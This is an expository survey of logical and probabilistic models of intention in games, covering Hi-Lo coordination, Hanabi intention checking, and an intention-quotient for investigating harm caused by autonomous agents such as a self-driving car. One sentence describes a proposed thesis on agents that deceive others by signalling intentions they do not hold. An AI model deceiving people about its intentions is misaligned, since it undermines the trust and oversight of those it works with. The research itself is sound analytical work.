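- If she intends *A* and intends *B*, she intends both together. With finitely many outcomes, she therefore has a most precise outcome-intention, contained in all the others. Her plans must also combine into one plan.
- At least one of her intended plans leads only to outcomes within her most precise outcome-intention. Roy calls this means-end coherence.
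- Her intentions do not commit her to a plan with a lower expected payoff than some other plan.

The last condition still lets an intention settle the choice between equally good plans, as Bratman thought it should.

Means-end coherence allows an agent to intend an outcome only if one of his plans guarantees it. In Roy's example, an agent can take 40 at once or have a coin flipped. Heads gives him 0, and tails lets him choose between 0 and 100. His best plan is to have the coin flipped and take the 100 if he can, for an expected payoff of 50. But he cannot coherently intend to get 100, because no plan of his makes the coin land tails, and raising the prize to 200 doesn't change this. By the same condition, Ann can intend to take the coast road and the harbour branch, but she cannot coherently intend to catch the ferry, because she has only a 0.9 chance of catching it.

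In games, this condition would prevent players from intending almost anything that depends on someone else's choice, so Roy drops it. He follows Bratman in allowing intentions of the form "I intend that we do this", which one person can have without any agreement with the others.

### Coordination in a Hi-Lo game

To see the effect of such intentions, suppose that Ann and her friend Ben want to travel together but cannot contact each other. Each must choose the morning or the evening ferry. Travelling together is worth 2 to each of them in the morning and 1 in the evening, and travelling separately is worth 0. Roy's example of a *Hi-Lo game* has the same payoffs.

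| | Ben: morning | Ben: evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: morning | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: evening | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that both should take the morning ferry, and in experiments people overwhelmingly make the corresponding choice. But both taking the evening ferry is also a Nash equilibrium, because if Ben takes it, Ann does best to take it too. If she thinks Ben will choose the morning with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* from the morning ferry and 1 − *p* from the evening one. The evening is better if *p* is below one third, and the standard theory does not require *p* to be higher.

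Roy adds two assumptions about intentions. First, each player intends one or more of the outcomes she likes best among those that are *feasible*, which here means that they result from a Nash equilibrium. The feasible outcomes are the two in which Ann and Ben travel together, and both prefer the morning, so each intends that they travel together in the morning. Second, players are *intention-rational*, meaning they do not choose an action that rules out everything they intend. Taking the evening ferry would rule out travelling together in the morning, so Ann and Ben both take the morning ferry.

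The restriction to feasible outcomes keeps players from counting on others to act foolishly. In another of Roy's games, each player would get 7 if the other chose an action that is worse for the person choosing it than some alternative, whatever their opponent does. Without the restriction, each player would intend to get 7 and so depend on the other making that mistake.

Roy's argument doesn't require Ann to know what Ben intends. This makes the result more general, but it also means her intention can lead her to act against her own expectations. If she thinks Ben will probably take the evening ferry, and puts *p* at 0.2, the morning ferry is worth 0.4 to her and the evening ferry 0.8, yet an intention-rational Ann still takes the morning ferry. A critic could say that the argument assumes what it was supposed to explain, since Ann's policy of intending the best feasible outcome is sensible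 only if she can expect Ben to have the same policy.

Roy also gives versions that address this by adding conditions on what the agents know. Bratman and the philosopher David Velleman held that I should intend that we do something only if I know that the others would intend it too if they knew of my intention. Roy shows that this conditional is too weak to ensure coordination, because if Ben doesn't know what Ann intends, it is true whatever he intends. Coordination is ensured if Ann and Ben each know that the other has the corresponding intention and will act on it, and each also knows that the other knows the same about them.

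Hi-Lo games are an easy case because everyone prefers the same outcome. In the Battle of the Sexes, a husband and wife want to go out together, but he prefers a boxing match and she prefers the ballet. An evening together is worth 2 to the one who prefers that event and 1 to the other, and an evening apart is worth 0 to both. If each intends their own favourite feasible outcome and acts on it, he goes to the boxing and she goes to the ballet, so both get 0. To coordinate, they must have intentions that share at least one outcome. Roy takes this condition from Bratman's idea that the plans of people who act together should mesh.

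### Intentions about other people's intentions

Roy (2009) formalizes these ideas as a logic in *A dynamic-epistemic hybrid logic for intentions and information changes in strategic games*. A state now specifies what each player does, knows and intends. A player intends φ if φ is true in every state compatible with his intentions, much as in Rao and Georgeff's logic.

Because states include intentions, a player can have intentions about what others intend. In Roy's example, two friends are each choosing between restaurant A and restaurant B. In one state, the situations compatible with the first friend's intentions are exactly those in which the second intends to meet at A. The first friend therefore intends that the second intend to meet at A, even though she is going to B herself. Roy leaves open whether people really have such intentions.

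Roy also examines how a game changes when intentions become public. Suppose it is common knowledge that both friends intend to meet at A, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If someone truthfully announces that neither will do anything that rules out what they intend, both can disregard B. Roy proves that when the players' intentions are common knowledge, such an announcement has the same effect as removing the choices that conflict with those intentions from the game.

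### What Jane learns from the drawer

An observer who knows someone's intention can also use it to learn about the world. In Rodenhäuser's main example, a cupboard has two drawers, one containing chocolate bars and the other containing copies of a recipe book the same size as the bars. Jane does not know which is which, but she knows that five-year-old Ian does, and that he intends to get some chocolate. She sees him take something from the top drawer but cannot see what it is. She then takes a recipe book from the bottom drawer without hesitation.

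In Rodenhäuser's logic, an intention is a set of events, each with a precondition, an effect and a condition for dropping the intention once the agent has carried it out. Jane starts with two possible states, one with chocolate in the top drawer and one with chocolate in the bottom drawer. Ian intends to take something from the top drawer in the first state and from the bottom drawer in the second. An action is available to him only if he knows that its precondition holds and the action matches his intention. Taking something from the top drawer does not match his intention in the second state, so when Jane sees him do it, she can rule that state out.

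It would not be enough for Jane to know that Ian *wants* chocolate, because he might have decided to resist the temptation.

Even when Jane knows Ian's intention, she can be certain where the chocolate is only because Rodenhäuser assumes that agents never make mistakes or deviate from their intentions. Suppose instead that Ian opens the wrong drawer one time in ten, and that Jane initially thinks the chocolate is equally likely to be in either drawer. After seeing him open the top drawer, she should assign probability 0.9 to the chocolate being there. If his choice of drawer had nothing to do with the chocolate, her probability would stay at 0.5.

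### When intentions affect payoffs

In the models above, agents who act on their intentions always do so. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, instead give each player an intended strategy and an actual strategy, which can differ, because people sometimes care about what others expect of them. A Bayesian game represents a player's private information and beliefs by her *type*. Standard types include beliefs about the other players' types but not about their strategies. Bjorndahl and colleagues let a player's type determine what she intends to do, so others can have beliefs about her intended strategy and payoffs can depend on those beliefs.

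In their bravery game, which they take from earlier work on psychological games, a man must act boldly or timidly while a friend watches. He prefers to be timid unless she expects him to be bold, because he does not want to disappoint her. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to his intending to be bold. In one version of the game, his payoff is 2 − *q* if he is bold and 3(1 − *q*) if he is timid. Being timid is better when 3(1 − *q*) > 2 − *q*, which means *q* < 1/2.

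An equilibrium here is a set of intentions that no player would want to depart from if everyone knew them. If the man intends to be bold and his friend knows it, *q* is 1. Being bold then gives him 1 and being timid gives him 0, so he sticks to his intention. If she knows that he intends to be timid, *q* is 0. Being timid then gives him 3 and being bold gives him 2, so this intention is stable too. In equilibrium, intended and actual strategies are the same, but checking whether an intention is stable requires comparing it with actions the player did not intend.

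Sometimes no intention is stable. If a player wants only to surprise an opponent who always knows what the player intends, the player will always do better by choosing an action other than the one he intends.

Bjorndahl and colleagues interpret the intended strategy broadly. It may be a plan that someone fails to carry out, such as a plan to exercise, or it may be what people of a certain type usually do. Their example of the second is a wealthy person in Connecticut who votes Democrat, although wealthy people there typically vote Republican. This voter may never have intended to vote Republican. The mathematics works for both readings because the payoffs depend on what others expect, whether or not the player ever intended it.

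### Intention in games of chance and trust

The models so far contain either other agents or chance, and mostly leave open how to combine the two. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) combines them in a stochastic multiplayer game, a Markov decision process in which the probability of each next state depends on the actions of all the agents together.

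The logic PRTL (probabilistic rational temporal logic) gives each agent a mental state made up of a set of goals and an intention. Play can change the physical state, and agents can also change their goals and intentions. An agent usually cannot observe another's mental state, so the model includes *preference functions*, probability distributions that represent what an agent expects about the mental states of others. The model derives the agent's beliefs from these functions. PRTL has separate operators for belief, goals, intention and capability.

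Huang and colleagues use these to define trust, partly in terms of whether one agent believes that another is able and willing to do something. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the total into 40 dollars, which he can either share, so that each has 20, or keep for himself. If Alice does not invest, they keep what they have. Since Bob gains more by keeping the money, the equilibrium is for Alice not to invest. But if she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Bob will share, investing is worth 12 dollars to her on average, more than the 10 she already has.

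PRTL's extra detail makes it much harder to use. The time needed to check a formula in Jamroga and colleagues' logic grows only in proportion to the length of the formula and the number of transitions in the model. No algorithm can check PRTL formulas in every case, because mental states may depend on the whole history of play. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions of PRTL that can be checked.

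### Where the intentions come from

None of these models determines what a player intends from the moves alone. Jamroga and colleagues mark the intended actions in advance, Roy and Rodenhäuser include intentions in the description of the players, and Huang and colleagues include them in the mental states. In their model, Alice's beliefs about Bob's intention can change as she watches him, but only because the model already specifies his possible mental states and how likely she thinks each one is. Bjorndahl and colleagues sometimes solve for the intentions instead of fixing them beforehand, but they use the players' payoffs and beliefs to do so, not the players' moves.

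Jane could work out where the chocolate was because she knew what Ian intended. If she had known where the chocolate was but not what he intended, she would have needed a rule for inferring his intention from the drawer he opened.

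## Can intention be read off the move judged most likely to succeed?

An observer who knows that Ian believes the chocolate is in the top drawer, and sees him open that drawer, will naturally conclude that he was looking for chocolate, because no other available action gave him a better chance of getting some. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues base a definition of intention on this kind of inference. A player intended a proposition if she chose the action she judged most likely to make it true, unless every action would have done equally well. To apply this best-action test, an observer has to know what the player could do, what she knew and what she expected of the other players, but not what she wanted, since the test is meant to find that out.

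### The surest action

Goudyme (2018), in *Modélisation logique de l'intentionnalité dans les jeux épistémiques*, had already worked out a simpler version. An agent brings about a result intentionally if he wanted it and knew what his action would do. If he did not want it, the result was an accident, and if he did not know the effect of his action, it was a stroke of luck. Because an agent might lie about what he wanted, Goudyme infers it from his actions, assuming that he is rational. If only one action leads to a result and he takes it, he must have wanted that result. If the effects are uncertain, one can rank the actions by how surely they lead to the result, and taking the surest one shows that he wanted it. An action that he wrongly expects to work shows his aim just as well.

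Strictly, rationality only supports inferring the action from the intention. Someone who wants a result and cares about nothing else will take the surest action, but someone with a different aim may take the same one. Goudyme discusses a man who fires a gun at a plate to hear the bang, and who cannot have the bang without breaking the plate. Goudyme accepts that one might just as well say the man was trying to break the plate, because an agent aims at a state of the world and not at a single result. Goudyme thereby gives up the distinction between an aim and a side effect that always comes with it.

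In Goudyme's worked example, a game of noughts and crosses, X has five free squares and can win at once by taking one of them. If he takes it, he intended to win, and otherwise he did not. But the other four squares are the best choices for making it true that X has *not* won after this move. On a strict reading of the test, a beginner who takes one of them because he overlooked the winning square therefore intended not to win on that move.

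Goudyme chose games because an observer can list all the moves and work out what each player knows. They also leave a record. The description of Goudyme's later thesis project, CRIL's *Logical modeling of intentionality in epistemic games*, points out that players often have little time to work out each other's intentions, whereas an analyst can go through a finished game at leisure and explain its good moves or question its bad ones. (CRIL is a computer science laboratory in Lens, in northern France.)

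### The value of a situation

The 2018 version covered only propositions that were true in every world the players could imagine. Goudyme thought counting worlds would be too complicated for a first model, but the 2020 paper does count them. It credits this idea to a 2018 thesis by Markus Eger, who had designed programs to play Hanabi.

In this model, a situation is a set of possible worlds, one of them actual, with links between the worlds that a player cannot tell apart. An action removes the worlds where it would have been impossible and changes some facts in the rest. A player may act without knowing exactly what she is doing, as when she places a card she cannot see. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues find this approach more natural for games than Lorini and Herzig's logic of attempts, which has only one future.

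At horizon zero, the value of a situation *S* for a proposition *p* is the share of the worlds the player considers possible in which *p* is true. If she cannot tell three worlds apart and *p* is true in two of them, the value is 2/3. For a horizon of *k* turns, the calculation works backwards:

- *v*₀(*S*, *p*) = (number of worlds she considers possible in which *p* is true) ÷ (number of worlds she considers possible)
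- *v*ₖ(*S*, *a*, *p*), the value of her action *a*, is an average of *v*ₖ₋₁(*S*′, *p*) over the situations *S*′ to which *a* might lead. In each world she considers possible, she averages over the moves she expects from the others, and then she averages over the worlds.
- *v*ₖ(*S*, *p*) = the highest value of *v*ₖ(*S*, *a*, *p*) among her actions

The set Best contains every action that reaches this highest value. If the player's action belongs to Best, she intended *p*, and otherwise any *p* that results is an accident. But if Best contains all her actions, none of them was intentional with respect to *p*. In turn-based games, players do nothing when it isn't their turn.

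Suppose she cannot tell two worlds apart. Action *a* leads to a situation worth 0.5 in both worlds, while action *b* leads to one worth 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Both actions average 0.5, so we cannot tell from her choice whether she was aiming at *p*.

The exception also handles the rain example that caused trouble for Cohen and Levesque. If Ann is sure it will rain whatever she does, all her actions have the value 1 and she does not intend the rain. For the same reason, she does not intend tautologies, such as "it will rain or it will not rain", whereas Rao and Georgeff's agents do. The exception works only if it is limited to moves she can make. An impossible move leads to an empty situation, which has the value 0, so if it counted among her actions, the possible ones would have a higher value even for a tautology.

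Ann's drive to the ferry fits the model if ten equally likely worlds replace her probabilities, with the harbour branch clear in nine of them and the motorway in six. The calculation then gives the same chances as before, 0.9 for the coast road and 0.6 for the motorway. Ann took the only best action both at home and at the fork, so she intended to catch the ferry, an intention that Roy's means-end coherence did not allow her. (By the same test she also set out to pass the lighthouse, which she does not care about.)

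The order of averaging and maximising matters. In the fog, Ann has to choose one turn for all the worlds she cannot tell apart, so the coast road is still worth only 0.45. The result also depends on the assumption that she will make the best choice later on. For the proposition that she misses the ferry after driving along the coast, the coast road is the best action at home, with a value of 1, because the village branch guarantees that outcome. Only her turn into the harbour branch shows that she was not trying to miss the ferry. An observer judging an outcome several steps away should therefore look at the whole sequence of her actions, as the 2020 paper recommends.

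### Hanabi with three cards

In Hanabi, players work together to build piles of cards in ascending order, scoring a point for each card they place. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a clue about that teammate's cards, discards a card, or tries to place one. If the card does not fit, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. After discarding or trying to place a card, the player draws a new one. Once the deck is empty, everyone has one more turn.

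Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues reduce the game to two players and three red cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 holds the 1, player 2 holds the 2, and the 3 is the only card in the deck. Player 1 can see the 2 but not her own card, so she considers two worlds possible. In one, she has the 1 and the 3 is in the deck, and in the other, those two cards are swapped. She tells player 2 that he has the 2. After his turn, she knows her own card and he has not discarded the 2. The question is whether she intended this outcome.

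Suppose first that she gives the clue. Player 2 can see her card, so he now knows where all the cards are. If she has the 1, he can keep a score of 3 possible by telling her so. Discarding the 2, or trying to place it before the 1 is on the table, would limit the team to 1 point. She therefore expects him to give the clue, which makes the proposition true, so its probability is 1. If she has the 3, the team can score at most 1 point whatever he does, so she considers his three moves equally likely. Only a clue makes the proposition true, so its probability is 1/3. The average over the two worlds is (1 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 2/3.

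The paper gives only the results for her other two moves, but we can derive them from the rules of the game. If she places or discards her card, she sees what it was and can work out what she has drawn. The proposition then depends only on what happens to the 2.

| Player 1's move | If her card is the 1 | If her card is the 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the clue | Player 2 gives a clue: 1 | Player 2 has no preference: 1/3 | 2/3 |
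| Place her card | Player 2 places the 2 on the 1: 1 | Player 2 has no preference: 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Discard her card | Player 2 has no preference: 1/3 | Player 2 has no preference: 1/3 | 1/3 |

Giving a clue and placing a card are tied for best, and discarding is worse. The exception does not apply, and Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues conclude that player 1 intended to learn her card without player 2 discarding his.

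### How much does a tie reveal?

This verdict is rather weak in light of their own comments on ties. They regard an intention as clear when there is only one best action. With two best actions out of ten, they think it still makes sense to speak of intention, but with five the choice could be due to chance, and with nine it is hard to speak of intention at all. They are considering thresholds to reflect this. In the Hanabi example, two of the three actions are best, so a player who chose at random would pass the test two times out of three.

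Taking a best action is weaker evidence of intention when more actions tie for best. Suppose an observer initially thinks the player is equally likely to be aiming at *p*, and so choosing at random among the best actions, or to be choosing at random among all her actions. If *m* of her *n* actions are best and she takes one of these, the probability that she was aiming at *p* rises from 0.5 to *n*/(*n* + *m*).

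| Best actions | Probability that she was aiming at *p* |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.91 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.67 |
| 2 of 3 (Hanabi) | 0.60 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.50 |

The rule's verdict changes from "intended" to "not intended" only in the last row, where all the actions are tied. The evidence changes gradually across the rows, so it doesn't support such a sharp boundary.

Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues point out that when nine out of ten actions are best for *p*, the remaining one is the only best action for making *p* false. In the Hanabi example, discarding is likewise the only best action for making the proposition false, with a 2/3 chance of doing so. If player 1 had discarded her card, the test would have given a clearer result, namely that she intended *not* to end up knowing her card with the 2 still in play. Her clue mainly shows that she did not have this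 intention.

The observer also has to consider other aims. A Hanabi player presumably wants a high score. Giving the clue and placing the card each leave a 1/2 chance that a score of 3 is still possible after two turns, and discarding leaves none. The same two moves are therefore best for this aim too, so seeing her give the clue doesn't help the observer tell which of the two aims she had. The method checks a proposition that someone has already proposed. Goudyme had suggested looking for a way to find such propositions, perhaps by picking out those that come true most often as the game proceeds.

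### What the player expects of others

The calculation predicts the other players' moves from their *utilities*, numbers that represent how good each move is for the player who makes it. It uses the utilities player 1 thinks player 2 has, even if she is wrong. Suppose she thinks that in one world his moves *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. She expects him to choose *a* or *b*, each with probability one half. If these lead to situations worth 0.8 and 0.6 for her proposition, that world is worth 0.7. If the only other world she considers possible is worth 0.3, the average across the two worlds is 0.5.

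Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues say that finding good utilities for a game is a separate research problem, but they propose a simple method based on the final score. For each world that player 2 might consider possible, player 1 works out the highest score the team could still reach after his move, averaging over whatever the others do at the same time. She then averages over the worlds he could not tell apart. If she does not know what he knows, she has to do this separately for each state of knowledge he might have.

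The paper deliberately sets her own utilities arbitrarily and does not use them, because the observer is trying to discover her aim. But her expectations about player 2 can affect whether her action counts as intentional. In the three-card game, suppose she thinks he always moves at random. Giving him the clue then has only a 1/3 chance of making the proposition true, because in either world just one of his three replies does so. Placing her card has a 1/2 chance. If it was the 1, the chance is 2/3, because the 2 is safe whether he places it or gives a clue, and if it was the 3, the chance is still 1/3. Placing the card is now the only best action, so whether the same clue counts as intentional, given the same knowledge of the cards, depends on whether she trusted her partner to think rather than move at random.

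### A program that acts on its intentions

Eger had used a similar calculation in reverse, to choose moves. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, describes a program that first sets a goal for each of its partner's cards: play, discard, possibly discard, or keep. For each clue it could give, the program then works out what the partner would know afterwards and predicts what he would do. It rejects any clue that would lead him to play a card he should not play, or to discard one he should play or keep. It gives each remaining clue points for every useful play or discard the clue would prompt, and chooses the one with the most points.

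The predictions are based on Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which people expect what they are told to be relevant and unambiguous. If someone tells you which of your cards are 2s, and a 2 might be playable, you will probably play one. A second, "full" version of the program applies the same reasoning to the clues it receives, so it infers its partner's intentions from his moves, as the best-action test is supposed to do.

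Eger and colleagues tested both versions against an earlier program by Osawa. In 10,000 simulated games, two copies of the full version scored 17.1 on average, and two copies of Osawa's program scored 12.8. But when the full version played with Osawa's program, they averaged only 6.9. Osawa's program sometimes gives random clues when it has no better move, and the full version treats these as deliberate. The full version's clues also often give Osawa's program too little information to act on. Reading intentions from moves helped when the partner chose moves as the reader assumed, but seems to have lowered scores substantially when the partner did not.

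With human partners the assumption held up fairly well. Of 224 people, 79 played their first game with Osawa's program, 73 with the version that only gives clues intentionally and 72 with the full version. People scored significantly higher with the second program than with Osawa's. The full version had a slightly higher peak but also many low scores, and its advantage over Osawa's program in first games was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.07). Over all 1,211 games that people went on to play, that advantage was clear. Players also tended to enjoy a program more when they rated its play as more intentional. These results concern scores and impressions, so they do not show how often anyone identified a particular intention correctly.

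A related thesis plan, *Intentional Agents for Epistemic Games*, proposes agents that deceive others by communicating intentions they do not have. An observer who did not allow for this would infer the false intention that the agent wanted to convey.

### Limits that the paper admits

The method treats all the worlds a player considers possible as equally likely. This causes no problems in the three-card game but can in the full one, which has three 1s of each colour and only one 5. An unseen card is therefore more likely to be a 1 than a 5, and Eger and colleagues' program keeps count of the copies still unaccounted for. The method could reflect this by treating each copy as a separate card, so that more worlds contain a 1. But counting copies does not capture what a player may learn from her partner's behaviour. If he would probably have given a clue about a playable card and did not, she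 has reason to think her cards are not playable. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues suggest using logics that give the worlds different weights.

They also assume that players can imagine every possible world and follow every line of play from it. This is hard even for a machine. Perrotin, in *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi*, calls it intractable to model the game in standard dynamic epistemic logic, which the 2020 paper uses. For human players, who cannot reason this far, Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues suggest counting an action among the best if its value is above some threshold, such as 80 per cent of the maximum.

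Suppose Ann takes the coast road, which gives her a 0.9 chance of catching the ferry, when a helicopter would give her a 0.95 chance. Under the strict rule, which accepts only the action most likely to succeed, she does not intend to catch the ferry. If the rule instead accepts any action with more than 80 per cent of the best available chance, the cut-off is 0.76 and the coast road passes. But this threshold also makes it more common for every option to count as best, in which case her choice reveals no intention. For example, if there is no helicopter and the motorway gives her a 0.75 chance, both roads count as best because 0.75 is more than 80 per cent of 0.9. Taking the coast road then reveals no intention, even though it is the better road. A graded measure, such as the one Cano, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose for Markov decision processes, does not need such a cut-off.

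The most awkward limit is that the more closely a proposition describes one particular situation, the more certain it is that the actions leading there will count as intentional. In the three-card game, suppose player 1 places her card hoping it is the 1. This move has a 1/2 chance of putting the 3 in the discard pile and losing the team a life, and her other moves have no chance of doing so. She therefore counts as intending to waste the 3 and lose a life. With enough detail, an observer can find such a proposition for almost any move. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues think more general propositions would characterise intentions better, but leave it to future work to define how general a proposition is.

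### The operator IX and the asymmetry thesis

A year later, the same four researchers presented the method as "intention checking". According to the abstract of *Checking Agent Intentions in Games*, the method takes a description of a game, a state and the action an agent performed there, and checks whether the agent acted with the intention of reaching a situation where *p* is true. The paper adds an operator IX to a logic of knowledge and time. IX(*p*) is true where the check finds that the agent acts with the intention of making *p* true in the next state. According to the abstract, IX satisfies the principles of Bratman's asymmetry thesis.

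This is easy to prove for the 2020 rule at a horizon of one step. Suppose a player's action is among the best for *p*, and at least one of her other actions is worse. No value is below 0, so the value of her action must be above 0. She therefore considers it possible that *p* will be true, which means she does not believe it will be false. The rule does not require the value to be 1, so she need not believe that *p* will be true either. Ann at the fork, with her 0.9 chance, is an example.

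Over longer horizons, the first half of the proof fails because the calculation assumes that the player will choose well later. Suppose Ann knows that she always turns into the village without thinking, and is sure she will do so today. The test still gives the coast road a value of 0.9 when she leaves home. If she takes it, she counts as intending to catch the ferry while believing that she will miss it, which the asymmetry thesis rules out. An operator confined to the next state avoids this problem because it involves no later choices by her. But it also cannot express her intention, on leaving home, to catch a ferry two steps away.

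One remedy would be to replace the best later choice with the one Ann expects to make. If she is sure she will turn into the village, the coast road is worth 0, so the motorway is the only best action and the short proof works again at any horizon. Goudyme's thesis extended the work to more complex games. According to its abstract, in the Université d'Artois' *Avis de Soutenance* (2022), it introduces several intention operators, all of which satisfy the principles of the asymmetry thesis.

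The proof also depends on taking "believing that *p* will be false" to mean that *p* is false in every outcome the player considers possible. Someone who buys a lottery ticket because it is the only way to win passes the test for intending to win, and she does not believe in this sense that she will lose, since she considers winning possible. But most people would say that she does believe she will lose. In that everyday sense of belief, the test allows her to intend to win while believing she will lose, which Bratman calls irrational.

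## How is intention judged when behaviour falls short of the best?

An agent who picks an action slightly worse than the best one fails the best-action test, even if she was trying hard and misread a signpost. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead measure how close the agent came to the best it could have done. They want to help investigators examine an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car, after it has caused harm, and distinguish intentional harm from negligence and accident. They use "intention" to mean only the state of the world that the agent plans towards.

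### Why an exact maximum is too strict

Cano Córdoba and colleagues model the situation as a Markov decision process, the agent as a policy and the outcome as a set of states. Three probabilities matter in each state *s*:

- *P*ₐ(*s*), the chance that the agent's own policy will ever reach the outcome from *s*
- *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*), the highest chance that any policy would give
- *P*ₘᵢₙ(*s*), the lowest chance that any policy would give

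If the agent knew everything about its environment, we could say that it shows evidence of intending the outcome when *P*ₐ(*s*) = *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*).

This rule resembles the best-action test, but it applies to the whole policy, including the choices the agent would actually make later. So if Ann always turns into the village without thinking, she no longer counts as intending to catch the ferry when she takes the coast road. One drawback is that the rule's probabilities come from the investigator's model of the world and no longer from the agent's own expectations.

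Real agents rarely reach the maximum in such a model. Their sensors are imprecise, they see only part of the situation, they have limited time to compute a policy, and they may be wrong about what others will do. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), extends the 2023 paper and sorts the reasons into three groups. The agent may not have trained for long enough, it may be balancing this outcome against other goals, or it may have learned in a world slightly different from the one where it now acts. Ann balances goals when she turns down the helicopter's 0.95 chance because of its cost.

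### The intention-quotient and the scope of agency

The *intention-quotient* rescales the agent's chance of bringing about the outcome so that the lowest possible chance is 0 and the highest is 1. The *scope of agency* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible chances.

quotient(*s*) = (*P*ₐ(*s*) − *P*ₘᵢₙ(*s*)) ÷ (*P*ₘₐₓ(*s*) − *P*ₘᵢₙ(*s*))

scope(*s*) = *P*ₘₐₓ(*s*) − *P*ₘᵢₙ(*s*)

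Suppose a policy gives the outcome a chance of 0.7, when the highest possible chance is 0.9 and the lowest is 0.1. The scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. When the helicopter is available, Ann's lowest chance of catching the ferry is 0, on the village branch, so her drive along the coast to the harbour has a quotient of 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. The drive is therefore strong evidence that she intends to catch the ferry, even though she turned down the helicopter.

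Unlike a cut-off at 80 per cent of the maximum, the quotient takes account of how badly the agent could have done. Suppose the available policies give chances of the outcome ranging from 0.7 to 0.9. An agent that achieves 0.75 passes the cut-off of 0.72, but its quotient is only 0.25.

When the scope is small, a quotient means little. If every policy gives the outcome a chance between 0.500 and 0.502, the policy that gives 0.502 has a quotient of 1, although the agent's choices made almost no difference. If it will rain whatever Ann does, the scope is 0 and the quotient is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore regard any verdict as weak when the scope is small.

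An agent usually passes through many states on the way to an outcome. To judge the whole sequence, called a *trace*, they average the quotients and give each state a weight equal to its scope:

trace quotient = Σ scope(*s*) × quotient(*s*) ÷ Σ scope(*s*)

Suppose the agent with the quotient of 0.75 moves on to a second state, where its quotient is 0.1 and the scope is 0.2. Weighting each quotient by its scope gives a trace quotient of (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.62, whereas a simple average would be 0.425. This could describe a driver who heads for a pedestrian and brakes only when braking can hardly help. Cano Córdoba discusses a similar trace and thinks such a late change would not exonerate the agent.

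Scope times quotient is *P*ₐ − *P*ₘᵢₙ, so the trace quotient is the total chance the agent added above the minimum, divided by the total it could have added.

To reach a verdict from these numbers, the investigator sets a minimum for the average scope and a lower and an upper threshold for the quotient. If the average scope is high enough, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, and one at or below the lower threshold is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases the verdict is "not enough evidence". Cano Córdoba and colleagues use 0.5 for the scope and 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient in their case study. With these values, the two-state trace has just enough scope, but its quotient of 0.62 lies between the thresholds, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". The thesis suggests adapting the thresholds to the standard of proof, which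 is stricter in criminal cases than in most civil ones.

The thesis proves that an agent's quotient for *avoiding* an outcome is 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, and that the scope is the same for both. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, a collision is therefore judged "non-intentional" exactly when there is evidence that the agent intends to avoid it. An agent that doesn't care either way may well have a quotient between the thresholds, and then it gets no verdict.

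### Looking at similar situations

When one trace does not provide enough evidence, Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine counterfactual traces, which are similar sequences of events in slightly different circumstances. They average the scope and the quotient over the original trace and the new ones. They add more batches until they can reach a verdict or hit a limit on the number of traces.

Such traces can be found in at least three ways. An expert can ask questions like "what if the car had been going more slowly?" and translate each into a trace. This takes a lot of work, so the investigator can instead describe each state by a list of variables, choose the ones worth varying and let a program sample new values within a permitted range. The third method requires a numerical measure of the distance between states, and accepts traces that stay close to the original throughout. Such a measure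 exists for any Markov decision process, but it takes a lot of computation, and it may be hard to explain why two states count as close.

Both automatic methods require the new sequence to be possible in the model and to end in the outcome. It does not have to be a sequence the agent under investigation would have produced. For example, a careful driver might never get into some of these situations, but we can still compute what its policy would do there.

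### A car hits a pedestrian

In the case study, a car drives along a 60-metre street and hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the view and part of the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and keep clear of the car. The model has about 120,000 states.

The comparison includes only policies that do not stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without this restriction, the safest policy might be to stay parked, and any normal driver would look dangerous by comparison. The restriction can change the result considerably. In the example with chances of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, if excluding overcautious policies raises the lowest chance from 0.1 to 0.4, the quotient falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and the scope from 0.8 to 0.5.

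On the original trace, the car had a quotient of 0.73, meaning it had behaved almost as if it were aiming for the pedestrian. Its average scope was only 0.18, meaning that on a slippery road with a blocked view it had little influence on whether they collided. The verdict was "not enough evidence". Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how ready the pedestrian was to step in front of a car, and whether the truck was there. They added five traces at a time and averaged the results over five runs.

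| Traces examined | Quotient | Average scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, they concluded that there was evidence the car intended to hit the pedestrian. The quotient had passed its threshold after the first batch, so the remaining batches mattered mainly because they raised the average scope. The scope was high in scenes with a drier road, a clear view and a bolder pedestrian. The verdict therefore rests mostly on what the policy would do when the car has more control. That is good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about this collision, which the car could have done little to prevent or bring about.

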